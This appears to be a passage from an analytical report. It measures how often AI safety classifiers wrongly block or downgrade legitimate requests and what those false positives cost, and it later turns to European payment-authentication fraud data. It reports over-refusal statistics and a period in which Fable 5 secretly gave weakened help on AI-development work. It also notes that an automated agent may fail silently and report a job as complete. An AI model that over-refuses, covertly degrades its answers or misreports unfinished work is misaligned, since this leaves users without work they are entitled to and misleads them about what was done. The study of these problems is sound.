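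There is separate evidence that accuracy improved. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In a separate test on harmful requests, the new classifiers scored at the top of the scale. That result gives no sign that the improvement came from letting obvious attacks through, but such a test cannot detect a small loss of protection on harder cases.

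Other models gained restrictions in the same period. Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable in biology and has classifiers similar to Fable 5's, so dual-use questions fall back to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Unlike Opus 5, Opus 5.5 also has a classifier for certain work on building advanced AI models. As models improve, safeguards that began on the most powerful model spread to the next tier, so a researcher who upgrades can meet more friction.

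By September, Anthropic had reported that its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, which implies that cybersecurity had the highest. It published no rates by category. All of these figures predate Fable 5.2.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Anthropic reported interruptions in under 5% of sessions, but outside testers reported much higher numbers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects the testers' results from the June version. The table lists them beside Anthropic's.

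| Who measured | What they counted | Share interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions, early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that the model carries out on its own | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible, because an overall rate is an average across fields, weighted by how much of the traffic each field supplies:

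overall rate = Σ (share of sessions in a field × interruption rate in that field)

Anthropic could truthfully report that safeguards interrupt under 5% of sessions even if every biology session triggered a fallback. Suppose 2% of sessions concern biology and 1.5% concern cybersecurity, and the safeguards interrupt all of these and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 2% + 1.5% + 0.965%, or about 4.5%. If the safeguards did interrupt every biology and cybersecurity session, an overall rate under 5% would mean that the two fields together made up less than 5% of all sessions.

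The benchmarks contain a different mix of tasks from everyday use. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded came on science questions, which probably make up a larger share of its index than of everyday use. Agents' Last Exam also has science tasks, and its tasks are long, so the classifiers have more chances to trigger. A benchmark's rate therefore depends on the tasks it includes and does not show the rate for users in general.

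Vals AI's scores show how much the mix of questions matters. The company scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. If both GPQA scores come from the same set of answers, Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the test, because the gap between the scores is the share of questions that it refused and Opus 4.8 then got right.

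Anthropic's over-refusal figures are lower still. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59% in the Claude app, where it receives extra safety instructions. The figures for Fable 5.1 were 0% and 0.34%. Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, so they measure only refusals by the model itself.

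In the example above, cutting biology fallbacks by 85% would reduce the overall rate from about 4.5% to 2.8%, even if professional virologists still got a fallback every time. The useful figure for them is the rate in their own field, ideally with elementary questions counted separately from research questions.

### Requests, sessions and people

A rate per request looks much smaller than a rate per session, even when both describe the same safeguard. If a classifier flags a proportion *p* of harmless requests, and each flag is independent of the others, the chance of at least one flag in *n* requests is:

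P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Take an assumed rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one interruption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

A programmer who leaves an AI agent to work through a large project can generate hundreds of requests without typing most of them, while a programmer who asks one question a day might go years without a false alarm from the same classifier.

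A rate per request can also be calculated from a rate per session. If 5% of sessions contain an interruption and every session has 100 independent requests, about 0.05% of requests are interrupted. If every session has only ten, the rate is about 0.5%. Anthropic did not publish the length of its sessions, so nobody outside the company can convert its launch figure into a rate per request.

The assumption that flags are independent fits real use poorly. A user who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another, and the classifier rereads the earlier question with each new message. At a flag rate of 0.05% of requests, with 100 requests in every session, flags would interrupt 5% of sessions if no session had more than one flag. They would interrupt only 0.05% of sessions if every request in an affected session were flagged. The real figure lies between these two, depending on how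 strongly flags cluster.

Interruptions also cluster by user. If each session carried an independent 5% chance of interruption, a user would have a 64% chance of at least one in 20 sessions. In practice, many users never ask about biology or security and may see no interruption for months, while a few see one every day. Per-session averages therefore overstate how many people are interrupted and understate how much of the friction falls on those few. Counting the affected users and how many times each was interrupted would avoid this.

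The same difficulty applies to comparisons between companies. Jordan's refusal tests gave identical prompts to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but converting those results into rates per session requires knowing what each company's customers ask. A fair comparison would need all three companies to count the same events over the same unit. A company that counts only refusals, for example, will look less restrictive than one that also counts fallbacks.

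### Safeguards that users cannot see

All these measurements require someone to notice the interruption. For two days after launch, users could not tell when Fable 5 was giving deliberately weakened help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it worked ("steering vectors"), and making small changes to the model itself. Simon Willison (2026) preserved the original system card passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

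Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The average again doesn't show how heavy the burden on those organisations might be. If all the affected requests were theirs and they produced 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who produced 1% of traffic, the share would have been about 3%.

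Nobody outside Anthropic could check any of these numbers. An outside tester would have needed an unrestricted copy of the same model to separate the safeguard's effect from the model's own limits. The developer also lacks information, because it can count how often its detector fired but gets few reports of false positives.

Anthropic said it enforced the restriction technically to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Secrecy may also have helped, since rule-breakers who see a notice know when to rephrase a request. But it exposed legitimate AI researchers to the same hidden restriction. Goldman reported objections from open-source developers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling".

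Anthropic reversed the policy within days. It told developers that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, according to a notice the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change on 11 June. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers, so the 0.03% estimate may not hold for the visible version.

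Outsiders can count interruptions when safeguards are visible, though not always easily. The API returns a reason and a category for each blocked request, so a business can count its own interruptions by field. Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log, not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the June testers had to search those logs to find out which model had done the work. A programmer who read only the answers could have missed the switch.

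## How can the harm of a false positive be put into numbers?

To weigh a safeguard's false positives against the harm it prevents, a developer needs to know how often they happen and how much harm each one does. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the harm per false positive for any AI product, but the kinds of harm are easy to list, and research on older security checks shows how to measure some of them.

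### The cost of one false positive

The expected cost of a false positive, *c*, has four parts:

*c* = *aV* + *wT* + (1 − *a*)*Q* + *L*

| Part | Meaning | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| *aV*, the lost task | *a* is the chance that the user gives up. *V* is what finishing the task would have been worth, minus whatever the user gets by other means. | Ask blocked users later whether and how they finished |
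| *wT*, lost time | *T* is the time spent rephrasing, appealing or proving identity. *w* is the value of an hour. | Time from the block to the next useful answer, multiplied by a wage |
| (1 − *a*)*Q*, lower quality | *Q* is the loss when a weaker model does the work. | Give both models the same tasks and have experts compare the results |
| *L*, later avoidance | The value of future tasks that the user no longer brings to the service, again minus what she gets elsewhere. | Compare later use by blocked users and similar unblocked ones |

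In an invented case, one blocked user in five gives up on a task worth $20, an average loss of $4 per block. Rephrasing takes six minutes, which at $30 an hour costs $3. The four in five who carry on get a weaker answer, worth $2.50 less to them, which adds an average of $2 per block. One blocked user in a hundred also stops using the service for work worth $100 to them, which adds $1 and brings the total to $10 per block.

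*V* varies the most, and may be close to zero for an idle question and very large for someone defending a computer network during an attack. It also depends on whether a person is there to notice the block. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused question, while an automated agent may fail silently and report the job as complete. For such an agent, *T* is zero and *a* is close to one, and the owner may not find out until the system it left unprotected fails.

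The usual way to estimate *T* is to multiply time by a wage. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, did this for security advice. He valued the time of 180 million online adults in the United States at twice the minimum wage, which made one hour from each of them worth $2.6 billion in total. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) applied a similar method to reCAPTCHAv2, Google's test for telling people from bots. It estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion sessions, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages. That is about 5.8 seconds, or 1.2 cents, per session.

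Short delays for everyone can waste more time in total than long delays for a few. In a million sessions, a 5.8-second check on every user takes about 1,600 hours, while blocks that hit 1% of sessions and waste six minutes each take 1,000. Valuing lost time at users' wages also misses some of the harm. Researchers who study administrative burden, the effort of dealing with public agencies, count the work of learning the rules and the stress of the process as well as the time spent complying. Blocked AI users bear these burdens too, because they have to guess what set off the classifier and may resent the suspicion.

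Benchmarks give a rough idea of *Q*. R&D World (2026) compiled Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5, for Fable 5, which is the same model with broader safeguards, and for Opus 4.8, the original fallback. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, they scored 80.3, 80.0 and 69.2. Moving a task from Mythos to Opus would therefore lower the chance of success by 11.1 points on average, but Fable scored only 0.3 points below Mythos, presumably because its safeguards rarely interfered. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the scores were 88.0, 84.3 and 82.7, so Fable lost 3.7 of the 5.3 points that separate Mythos from Opus. If a task is worth $20, an 11-point drop in the chance of success costs about $2.20. This calculation is crude because flagged tasks are not a random sample and a weaker answer can be worse than no answer if the user trusts it.

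### What users do after a refusal

The best evidence on whether refusals drive people away comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Users who meet a refusal ask different things from users who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Kireyev instead matched conversations that opened with nearly identical prompts. Because language models write with some randomness, a model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time, so chance partly decides which user gets the refusal. He adjusted statistically for the remaining differences and checked whether the user sent another message after the first reply.

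The data covered 15 models in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Some models appeared in more than one pool of users, and 13 combinations of model and pool had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For Koala-13b, an older open model, the gap between refused and answered conversations was 21 points before the adjustment and about 3 after it. A raw comparison overstates the effect of refusals because people who ask risky questions tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

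The harm of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o lowered the outcome by 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky content. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimated effect was positive, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Kireyev attributed the positive estimate to persistent users, because 78% of their non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the same request. Users who keep typing may be wasting time rather than enjoying the service.

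These figures are closer to *a*, the chance of giving up on the task, than to *L*. They cover only one conversation, so they don't measure whether the user came back the next day. They also include requests that the model was right to refuse, and the two collections attract enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which a single failure to make progress came before about 45% of long-term abandonments. Most of those failures were not safety refusals, and they may not have caused the abandonments.

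### Rare harm and many false positives

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones.

- Catches: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False positives: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one block in a hundred stops a malicious user. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, the same classifier would be right in 99 of every 100 blocks. *SITO* (2026), an assessment of a commercial tool that screens messages for fraud and child abuse, warns of this discrepancy, which intrusion-detection specialists have long known about.

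A low share of correct blocks doesn't make the classifier a bad one. If each catch averts harm worth *B*, the benefit is 99*B* and the cost is 9,999*c*. Blocking pays when

*B* > (9,999 / 99)*c* = 101*c*

At $10 per false positive, each catch has to avert more than $1,010 of harm. For any base rate π, false positive rate *f* and detection rate *d*, the break-even is

*B* / *c* > (1 − π)*f* / (π*d*)

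The table keeps detection at 99% and varies the other two.

| Malicious sessions per million | False positive rate | Break-even *B* / *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 101 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,101 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 505 |

The 0.05% rate is realistic for a narrow classifier. Cunningham and colleagues reported that refusal rate on production traffic, nearly all of which is presumably legitimate. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside attackers a year earlier refused about 44% of traffic in Claude's app. At that rate, the break-even in the table's first row would be about 4,400. Both systems targeted weapons-related content, and a classifier that covers more topics, such as Fable 5's, will block more.

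The same arithmetic works for a change in strictness. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that attaching a blank image to a text request made several models more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of harmless but sensitive prompts with the image and 12% without it. Its harmful answers to a matching set of harmful prompts fell from 18% to zero. The image therefore raised false refusals by 51 points and cut harmful answers by 18 points, a ratio of 2.8. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, for the extra caution to be worthwhile, a harmful answer would have to be 26 times worse than a false refusal if 10% of requests are harmful, 280 times worse at 1%, and 2,800 times worse at 0.1%. The ratio varied by a factor of 2.4 across three models, which changes the result far less than the share of harmful requests does.

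The right base rate here is the harmful share of *sensitive* requests, because the image hardly changed refusals of neutral requests on most of the models. That share is higher than the harmful share of all traffic, so using the overall figure would make the extra caution look worse than it is.

Counting catches can also understate the benefit of a check. Herley argued that practically every warning about a website's security certificate was a false alarm, and he knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user. He also observed that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because their operators would rather go without one than risk a warning. Attackers may avoid a check that works, so a check can have some value even if it catches nobody. If an AI classifier deters people from attempting misuse, the break-even formula leaves out that benefit.

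### Where to set the threshold

The break-even formula applies to a whole classifier, but a similar comparison gives the rule for a single request. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, and *H* the harm that follows if the request is harmful and the model answers it.

1. Answering has an expected cost of *pH*.
2. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because a block costs *c* only if the request was legitimate.
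3. Blocking is therefore better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*.
4. Solving for *p* gives the threshold: block when *p* > *c* / (*H* + *c*).

With *c* at $10, the threshold falls quickly as *H* rises.

| *H* | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1,010 | 1 in 102 |
| $100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 100 million |

The top row matches the base-rate example, in which 99 of 10,098 blocked sessions, or one in 102, were malicious. The bottom row shows why a developer might want a wide safety margin. If one harmful answer could contribute $1 billion of damage, it makes sense to block a request that is 99.9999% likely to be harmless. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for Fable 5's broad biology block, though without figures.

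A large *H* can also make the threshold impractically strict. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and *H* is $1 billion, an average request is 10,000 times over the threshold. The developer would then have to block every request that the classifier couldn't clear with extraordinary confidence, or not release the model. Nobody can check such confidence directly, because testing whether a score means "one in 100 million" would take hundreds of millions of labelled requests. When *H* is this large, the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about *H*.

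Reducing *c* is often easier than estimating *H*. If falling back to a weaker model costs a legitimate user $1 and a refusal costs her $10, the developer can set the threshold about ten times lower for the same total cost per request, provided the weaker model gives an attacker little help. The first stage of a two-stage classifier can tolerate more false alarms for the same reason. tairc argues in *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* that an organisation's tolerance for false refusals should depend on whether the error is reversible and whether a person can step in.

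### Counting only the harm that the model adds

Counting the whole damage of an attack exaggerates *H*. Suppose an attack would do $10 million of damage and has a 2% chance of success without the model and 3% with it. The model adds one percentage point, so *H* is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If *c* is $10, the threshold is about one in 10,000. Using the full $10 million would lower it to one in a million, which would let through far fewer legitimate requests.

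*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) writes this as a sum over the ways of causing harm, or pathways. For each pathway *j*, expected harm is the number of attempts *N* times the chance of success *P* times the damage per success *h*. The added harm is

Δ*E* = Σ (*N P h* with AI − *N P h* without AI)

An AI system can raise any of these three factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios, treating the number of attackers and the number of attempts by each as separate factors. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase. A developer who asks only whether the model makes attacks more damaging could therefore miss much of the added harm.

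*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the difference. Experts first judge how an amateur's chance of causing large-scale harm grows with the time spent trying, and how much time amateurs are willing to spend. The developer uses these judgments to estimate the risk without the AI model. Hired testers then try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and the developer estimates the risk with the safeguarded model from how long they take. Subtracting the first risk from the second gives the added harm. To find the value of a safeguard, the developer would instead compare the model's risk with and without that safeguard. To calculate *H* for one request, the developer also has to estimate how much one answer contributes to the harm, and how likely the attacker is to get that answer on the next try.

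The choice of baseline is contentious. If people can already get the same help from other models, blocking it prevents little harm. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing new models only with existing ones. If ten releases each raise an attack's chance of success by one percentage point, each increase looks minor, but together they add ten percentage points. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot withdraw them. A comparison with a world without AI captures the total increase, but it overstates how much harm one developer's block can prevent today.

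By this reasoning, Fable 5's biology block is better justified than a block on routine searches for software flaws. Anthropic judged that the model could give a malicious biologist capabilities available nowhere else, whereas weaker models had found the same software flaws in the company's July tests. Anthropic also said in July that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique offensive capabilities, but that describes the model with its safeguards on, and *H* depends on what the model could do without them.

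### Measuring false positives and their cost

A developer can count flags before they affect any user by running a classifier in "shadow mode", where it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes operators introducing new controls this way in a system that manages companies' AI use. The method can expose mistakes quickly. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a tool that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output misread a repeated star-rating field on its first run, an error that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it within hours, and the tool then raised no flags for 26 days.

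Shadow mode doesn't measure how users react to blocks, because it doesn't block any requests. It also lets harmful requests through, so a developer cannot responsibly use it alone on a dangerous new model. The developer can run a candidate classifier in shadow mode behind a stricter live one, but the traffic then comes from users who have already adapted to the stricter classifier.

Someone still has to decide which flags were wrong. Experts can label a random sample of them. In the base-rate example, a sample of 500 flags would contain about five malicious sessions, which is enough to show that nearly all flags are false positives. Calculating the false positive rate also requires the number of legitimate sessions. Sampling can't find the misses, because only one of the 989,902 sessions that the classifier let through is malicious, so developers have to plant test attacks. Dual-use questions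 may stay ambiguous even after expert review, because experts see a request's text but not its purpose.

How an evaluator counts refusals can change the result. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Haiku 4.5 refused none. One common convention leaves refusals out of the count. For Sonnet 5, that would exclude more than a third of the harmless sequences, all of them cases where a legitimate user got no assessment.

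Randomised changes in friction give the most direct estimate of what a safeguard does to users. The developer applies a stricter setting to a random half of users, then compares the two halves on how many finish their tasks, how long they take and how many return. Microsoft ran a randomised test on payments. Kireyev notes that such tests raise an ethical problem for AI, because the developer would have to answer risky requests that it would otherwise refuse. A developer could avoid much of this problem by randomising only within the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless, or by randomising what happens after a request is flagged, such as whether the user gets a fallback or a refusal with an appeal button. Companies that build on another firm's model face a different obstacle, since they usually cannot change its refusals. Randomised tests would also miss effects that appear after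 the experiment ends and effects on colleagues who hear about the blocks.

Kireyev's own method needs only existing logs and costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. It works poorly for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68% of the risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that chance decided few of the outcomes, which left little to compare.

Time logs can supply *T*, but they don't show whether a user spent ten minutes rewording a question or taking a break. They also end when the user leaves, so they omit any time spent finishing the job by hand, and the users who lost the most time this way appear to have lost the least.

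Willingness to pay combines all the parts of *c* into one figure. A developer could sell a fast human review of blocked requests and see how many users buy it, or ask users how much they would pay for fewer blocks. Both measures depend on income, so a student's lost thesis chapter may count for less than a company's minor delay. They also leave out benefits to people other than the user, such as patients who might be helped by a researcher's stalled work.

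Surveys can measure frustration and lost trust, which logs don't record. According to Kireyev, earlier surveys on refusals had about 105 and 480 participants and asked for ratings. Pasch analysed about 50,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers and found that refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. Votes and ratings show that people dislike refusals, but users dislike correct refusals too, and neither measures how much harm a refusal did.

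All of these methods have trouble measuring the harm to people who stop asking. Suppose virologists send 100 legitimate questions a week and the classifier blocks 20. After a month they give up on some subjects and send only 40 questions, of which it blocks 8. False positives have fallen by 60%, but the classifier hasn't improved, and the virologists now get 32 answers a week instead of 80. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* sensibly advises security teams to monitor refusal rates, but that would miss this change because the rate is still 20%. To detect it, a developcould track how many questions users ask on a subject before and after their first block, and compare them with similar users who weren't blocked. People who never signed up because of the safeguards leave no record, so only a survey of the whole profession would find them.

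### How an average hides concentrated harm

Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 users who each have ten sessions in a month, and 1,000 of the users are microbiologists. The classifier makes 9,999 false positives, and 8,000 of them affect the microbiologists.

| | Microbiologists | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| False positives | 8,000 | 1,999 | 9,999 |
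| Share of sessions blocked | 80% | 0.2% | 1% |
| False positives per user per month | 8 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The average of one false positive per user every ten months describes hardly anyone's experience. A microbiologist loses eight out of ten sessions to false positives, while other users can expect one block in about four years.

The total cost also changes, because the eighth block in a month doesn't cost the same as the first. At $10 each, the false positives cost about $100,000. But a microbiologist who loses 80% of her sessions probably can't use the service for her research at all. If that costs her $500 a month, the microbiologists lose $500,000 in total and everyone else loses about $20,000. The break-even harm per catch then rises from $1,010 to about $5,250, with the same classifier and the same 1% false positive rate. Repeated blocks could also cost less than $10 each if users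 quickly learn to go elsewhere, so a developer has to measure the cost for heavily affected users separately.

Real models concentrate their errors on certain kinds of prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 6.7% to 86.7% on harmless prompts about deception but stayed at 2% on neutral prompts.

The burden can fall on social groups as well as professions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, notes that safety classifiers often react too strongly to content about marginalised groups. A developer can find the affected professions by sorting flags by subject and counting how many users receive most of them. Finding the affected social groups is harder, because the developer may not know which groups its users belong to, and collecting that information would add more friction.

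## Did mandatory payment authentication reduce fraud?

Online card fraud fell sharply in Europe while banks were introducing strong customer authentication (SCA). The checks probably caused part of the fall, but it is uncertain how much, because other things changed in the same years. Total payment fraud has risen since then, mostly because criminals persuade people to approve payments themselves, which identity checks do little to prevent.

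### The fall in Italy

*The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023), a Bank of Italy paper, analyzes half-yearly reports from more than 500 Italian payment firms. The reports cover the second half of 2019 to the end of 2021, when most firms moved to strong customer authentication (SCA). The table covers remote payments, mostly online purchases, made by card or e-money (which includes prepaid cards). The last column shows how much fraud there would have been if the fraud rate had stayed at its 2019 level.

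| Half-year | Payments (€bn) | Share with SCA | Fraud (€m) | Fraud rate | Fraud at the 2019 rate (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 24.1 | 11% | 43 | 0.179% | 43 |
| Early 2020 | 25.4 | 11% | 45 | 0.178% | 46 |
| Late 2020 | 30.1 | 20% | 42 | 0.140% | 54 |
| Early 2021 | 31.8 | 39% | 33 | 0.105% | 57 |
| Late 2021 | 35.6 | 47% | 37 | 0.105% | 64 |

The fraud rate fell by 52% for cards, 30% for e-money and 41% for the two combined. The amount stolen fell much less, from €43 million to €37 million, because online spending rose by nearly half.

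The timing of changes in the fraud rate only loosely matches the spread of strong customer authentication (SCA). The rate dropped by about a fifth in late 2020, when the share of payments with SCA rose by nine percentage points, but it didn't change in late 2021, when the share rose by another eight.

The fall is also larger than one would expect from SCA alone. If authentication prevented all fraud in the payments it covered, and those payments were of average risk, raising its share of payments from 11% to 47% would shrink the unprotected share from 89% to 53% and cut the fraud rate by 40%. If it prevented only 58% of fraud in those payments, which is Cologgi's estimate for cards, the cut would be 22%. Something else probably contributed. Banks may have improved their monitoring at the same time, and the pandemic may have brought many honest shoppers online, which would lower the fraud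 rate without reducing the amount of fraud. It's also possible that banks authenticated the riskiest payments first, in which case SCA could have prevented more fraud than its share of payments suggests.

### How Cologgi estimated the effect

To separate SCA from other changes, Cologgi compared each bank with itself over time. His equation is

log(fraud*ᵢₜ*) = α + *x* · log(payments*ᵢₜ*) + *uᵢ* + *hₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

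*i* is the bank and *t* is the half-year. The bank fixed effect *uᵢ* absorbs anything about a bank that stays the same, such as unusually cautious customers. The time effect *hₜ* absorbs anything that affected all banks alike in a given half-year, such as a lockdown. The constant α sets the overall level, and ε*ᵢₜ* is the unexplained remainder. Cologgi ran the equation once with the value of authenticated remote payments and once with the value of unauthenticated ones.

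Because fraud and payments both enter as logarithms, *x* is an elasticity, the percentage change in fraud that accompanies a 1% rise in payments. For domestic card payments, it was 0.127 with SCA and 0.305 without. A 10% rise in authenticated payments therefore went with about 1.3% more fraud, and a 10% rise in unauthenticated payments with about 3% more. Cologgi reads the gap as a difference in risk:

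(0.127 − 0.305) / 0.305 = −58%

The same calculation gave 81% lower risk for domestic e-money payments, 61% lower for card payments to other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), and 52% lower for card payments outside the EEA. The EEA consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. When Cologgi used the number of payments instead of their value, the risk for domestic cards was 69% lower.

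### Problems with the 58%

An elasticity depends on how large a group of payments is as well as on how risky it is. In both of Cologgi's regressions, the fraud figure is the total for all payments and not just for the group whose growth he is measuring. Suppose there are two groups, with payment values *P*₁ and *P*₂ and fraud rates *r*₁ and *r*₂. Total fraud is then

*F* = *r*₁*P*₁ + *r*₂*P*₂

If *P*₁ grows by 1% and nothing else changes, *F* grows by (*r*₁*P*₁ / *F*)%. The elasticity is therefore the group's share of all fraud, which is small for a small group even if its payments are no safer than the rest.

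Over the whole period, 27% of the remote payments in the table were authenticated and 73% were not. If both groups had the same fraud rate, the elasticities would be 0.27 and 0.73, and Cologgi's formula would make authenticated payments appear more than 60% safer even though authentication had made no difference. A figure close to 58% could therefore result from the sizes of the two groups alone. This test is rough, because the 27% is an average over cards and e-money and each bank has its own mix.

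The e-money results raise the same doubt. The fraud rate on domestic remote e-money payments was 0.056% with SCA and 0.053% without, yet the elasticities imply that SCA made these payments 81% safer. Cologgi argues that aggregate rates hide both large differences between payment firms and the spread of SCA over time. That may explain some of the discrepancy. The small share of payments that had SCA may also explain some of it.

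Banks also chose when to adopt SCA, within the legal deadlines. Fixed effects don't remove differences that develop within a bank over time. If a bank introduced SCA in early 2021 and upgraded its fraud monitoring in the same months, the estimated effect of SCA will include the effect of the upgrade. SCA can also look less effective than it is if banks authenticate the payments that look most suspicious, because those payments will contain more fraud than a random selection would. A more direct test would compare total fraud rates at early-adopting and late-adopting banks, before and after the early group switched.

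### The money saved

Cologgi's estimate of the money saved doesn't use the elasticities, so it avoids the problem of group size. He assumed that without SCA the fraud rate would have stayed at 0.179%. Fraud over the five half-years would then have totaled €264 million instead of €201 million, a saving of €63 million, or about €25 million a year.

That average understates the saving once SCA was widespread, because the first half-year is the baseline and contributes nothing, while about €51 million of the total comes from 2021. But the calculation attributes the entire fall in the fraud rate to SCA, so the estimated saving is probably too high unless fraud rates would otherwise have risen. Even if SCA caused the entire fall, it saved about 75 cents for every €1,000 of online payments in 2021, and merchants also lost some legitimate sales because of the checks.

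### Fraud across Europe

Fraud also fell outside Italy. According to EBA (2024), an opinion from the European Banking Authority, average fraud rates for card payments fell by 40% to 60% while firms moved to SCA in 2020 and 2021. This is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes during the period may have contributed to the fall.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* has the newest Europe-wide figures. They cover 2022 to 2024, when strong customer authentication (SCA) was already compulsory, so they can be used to compare payments with and without SCA, but not the years before and after the mandate. Even under the mandate, firms applied SCA to 36% of remote card payments in 2022, or 55% by value, because the rules allow exemptions and don't cover all payments.

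Fraud in the EEA came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or 2 cents per €1,000, a rate that had been stable since 2022. The rate is low partly because large bank transfers dominate the total value of payments. For remote card payments it was 0.091%, 13 times the rate for in-person card payments.

| 2024 | Bank transfers | Card payments |
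|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €2.5 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Fraud rate by value | 0.001% | 0.033% |
| Average fraudulent payment | €2,155 | €76 |
| Customers' share of the losses | about 85% | 38% |

The most quoted figure supporting SCA is that the card fraud rate was 17 times higher when the recipient's payment firm was outside the EEA than when the payment was domestic. European law doesn't require SCA for payments that leave the EEA, and the EBA and ECB see the gap as a sign that the requirement works. But foreign payments are riskier for other reasons too. Even authenticated card payments had substantially more fraud when they went outside the EEA. In Cyprus, card fraud was about 24 times more likely in cross-border payments than in domestic ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). The country's central bank attributed this to differing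 regulations and weak cooperation between payment firms.

Comparing payments with similar destinations removes some of these differences and leaves a much smaller gap. Card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with SCA within the EEA, and three times the rate outside the EEA. Within the EEA, authenticated payments therefore had a 50% lower fraud rate, which is close to Cologgi's result.

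This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authentication either, because the two groups contain different kinds of payments. Firms can skip authentication for purchases they judge safe, which should make unauthenticated payments look safer. But the unauthenticated group also includes payments that merchants start themselves under an earlier agreement. These had high fraud rates, which makes the group look riskier.

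Bank transfers with strong customer authentication (SCA) had higher fraud rates than transfers without it. The EBA and ECB explain that firms tend to apply SCA to larger or riskier transfers and to skip it for safe ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that SCA causes transfer fraud, and the same caution applies to comparisons in which authenticated payments look safer.

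### India and Japan

India and Japan have also made authentication compulsory for online card payments. The Reserve Bank of India required a second factor from August 2009, ten years before Europe's original deadline. Under Japan's card industry security guidelines, online merchants had to adopt 3-D Secure by the end of March 2025. Neither country seems to have published the fraud and completion rates from before and after its mandate needed for a comparison like the Italian one.

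### Why totals for transfer fraud differ

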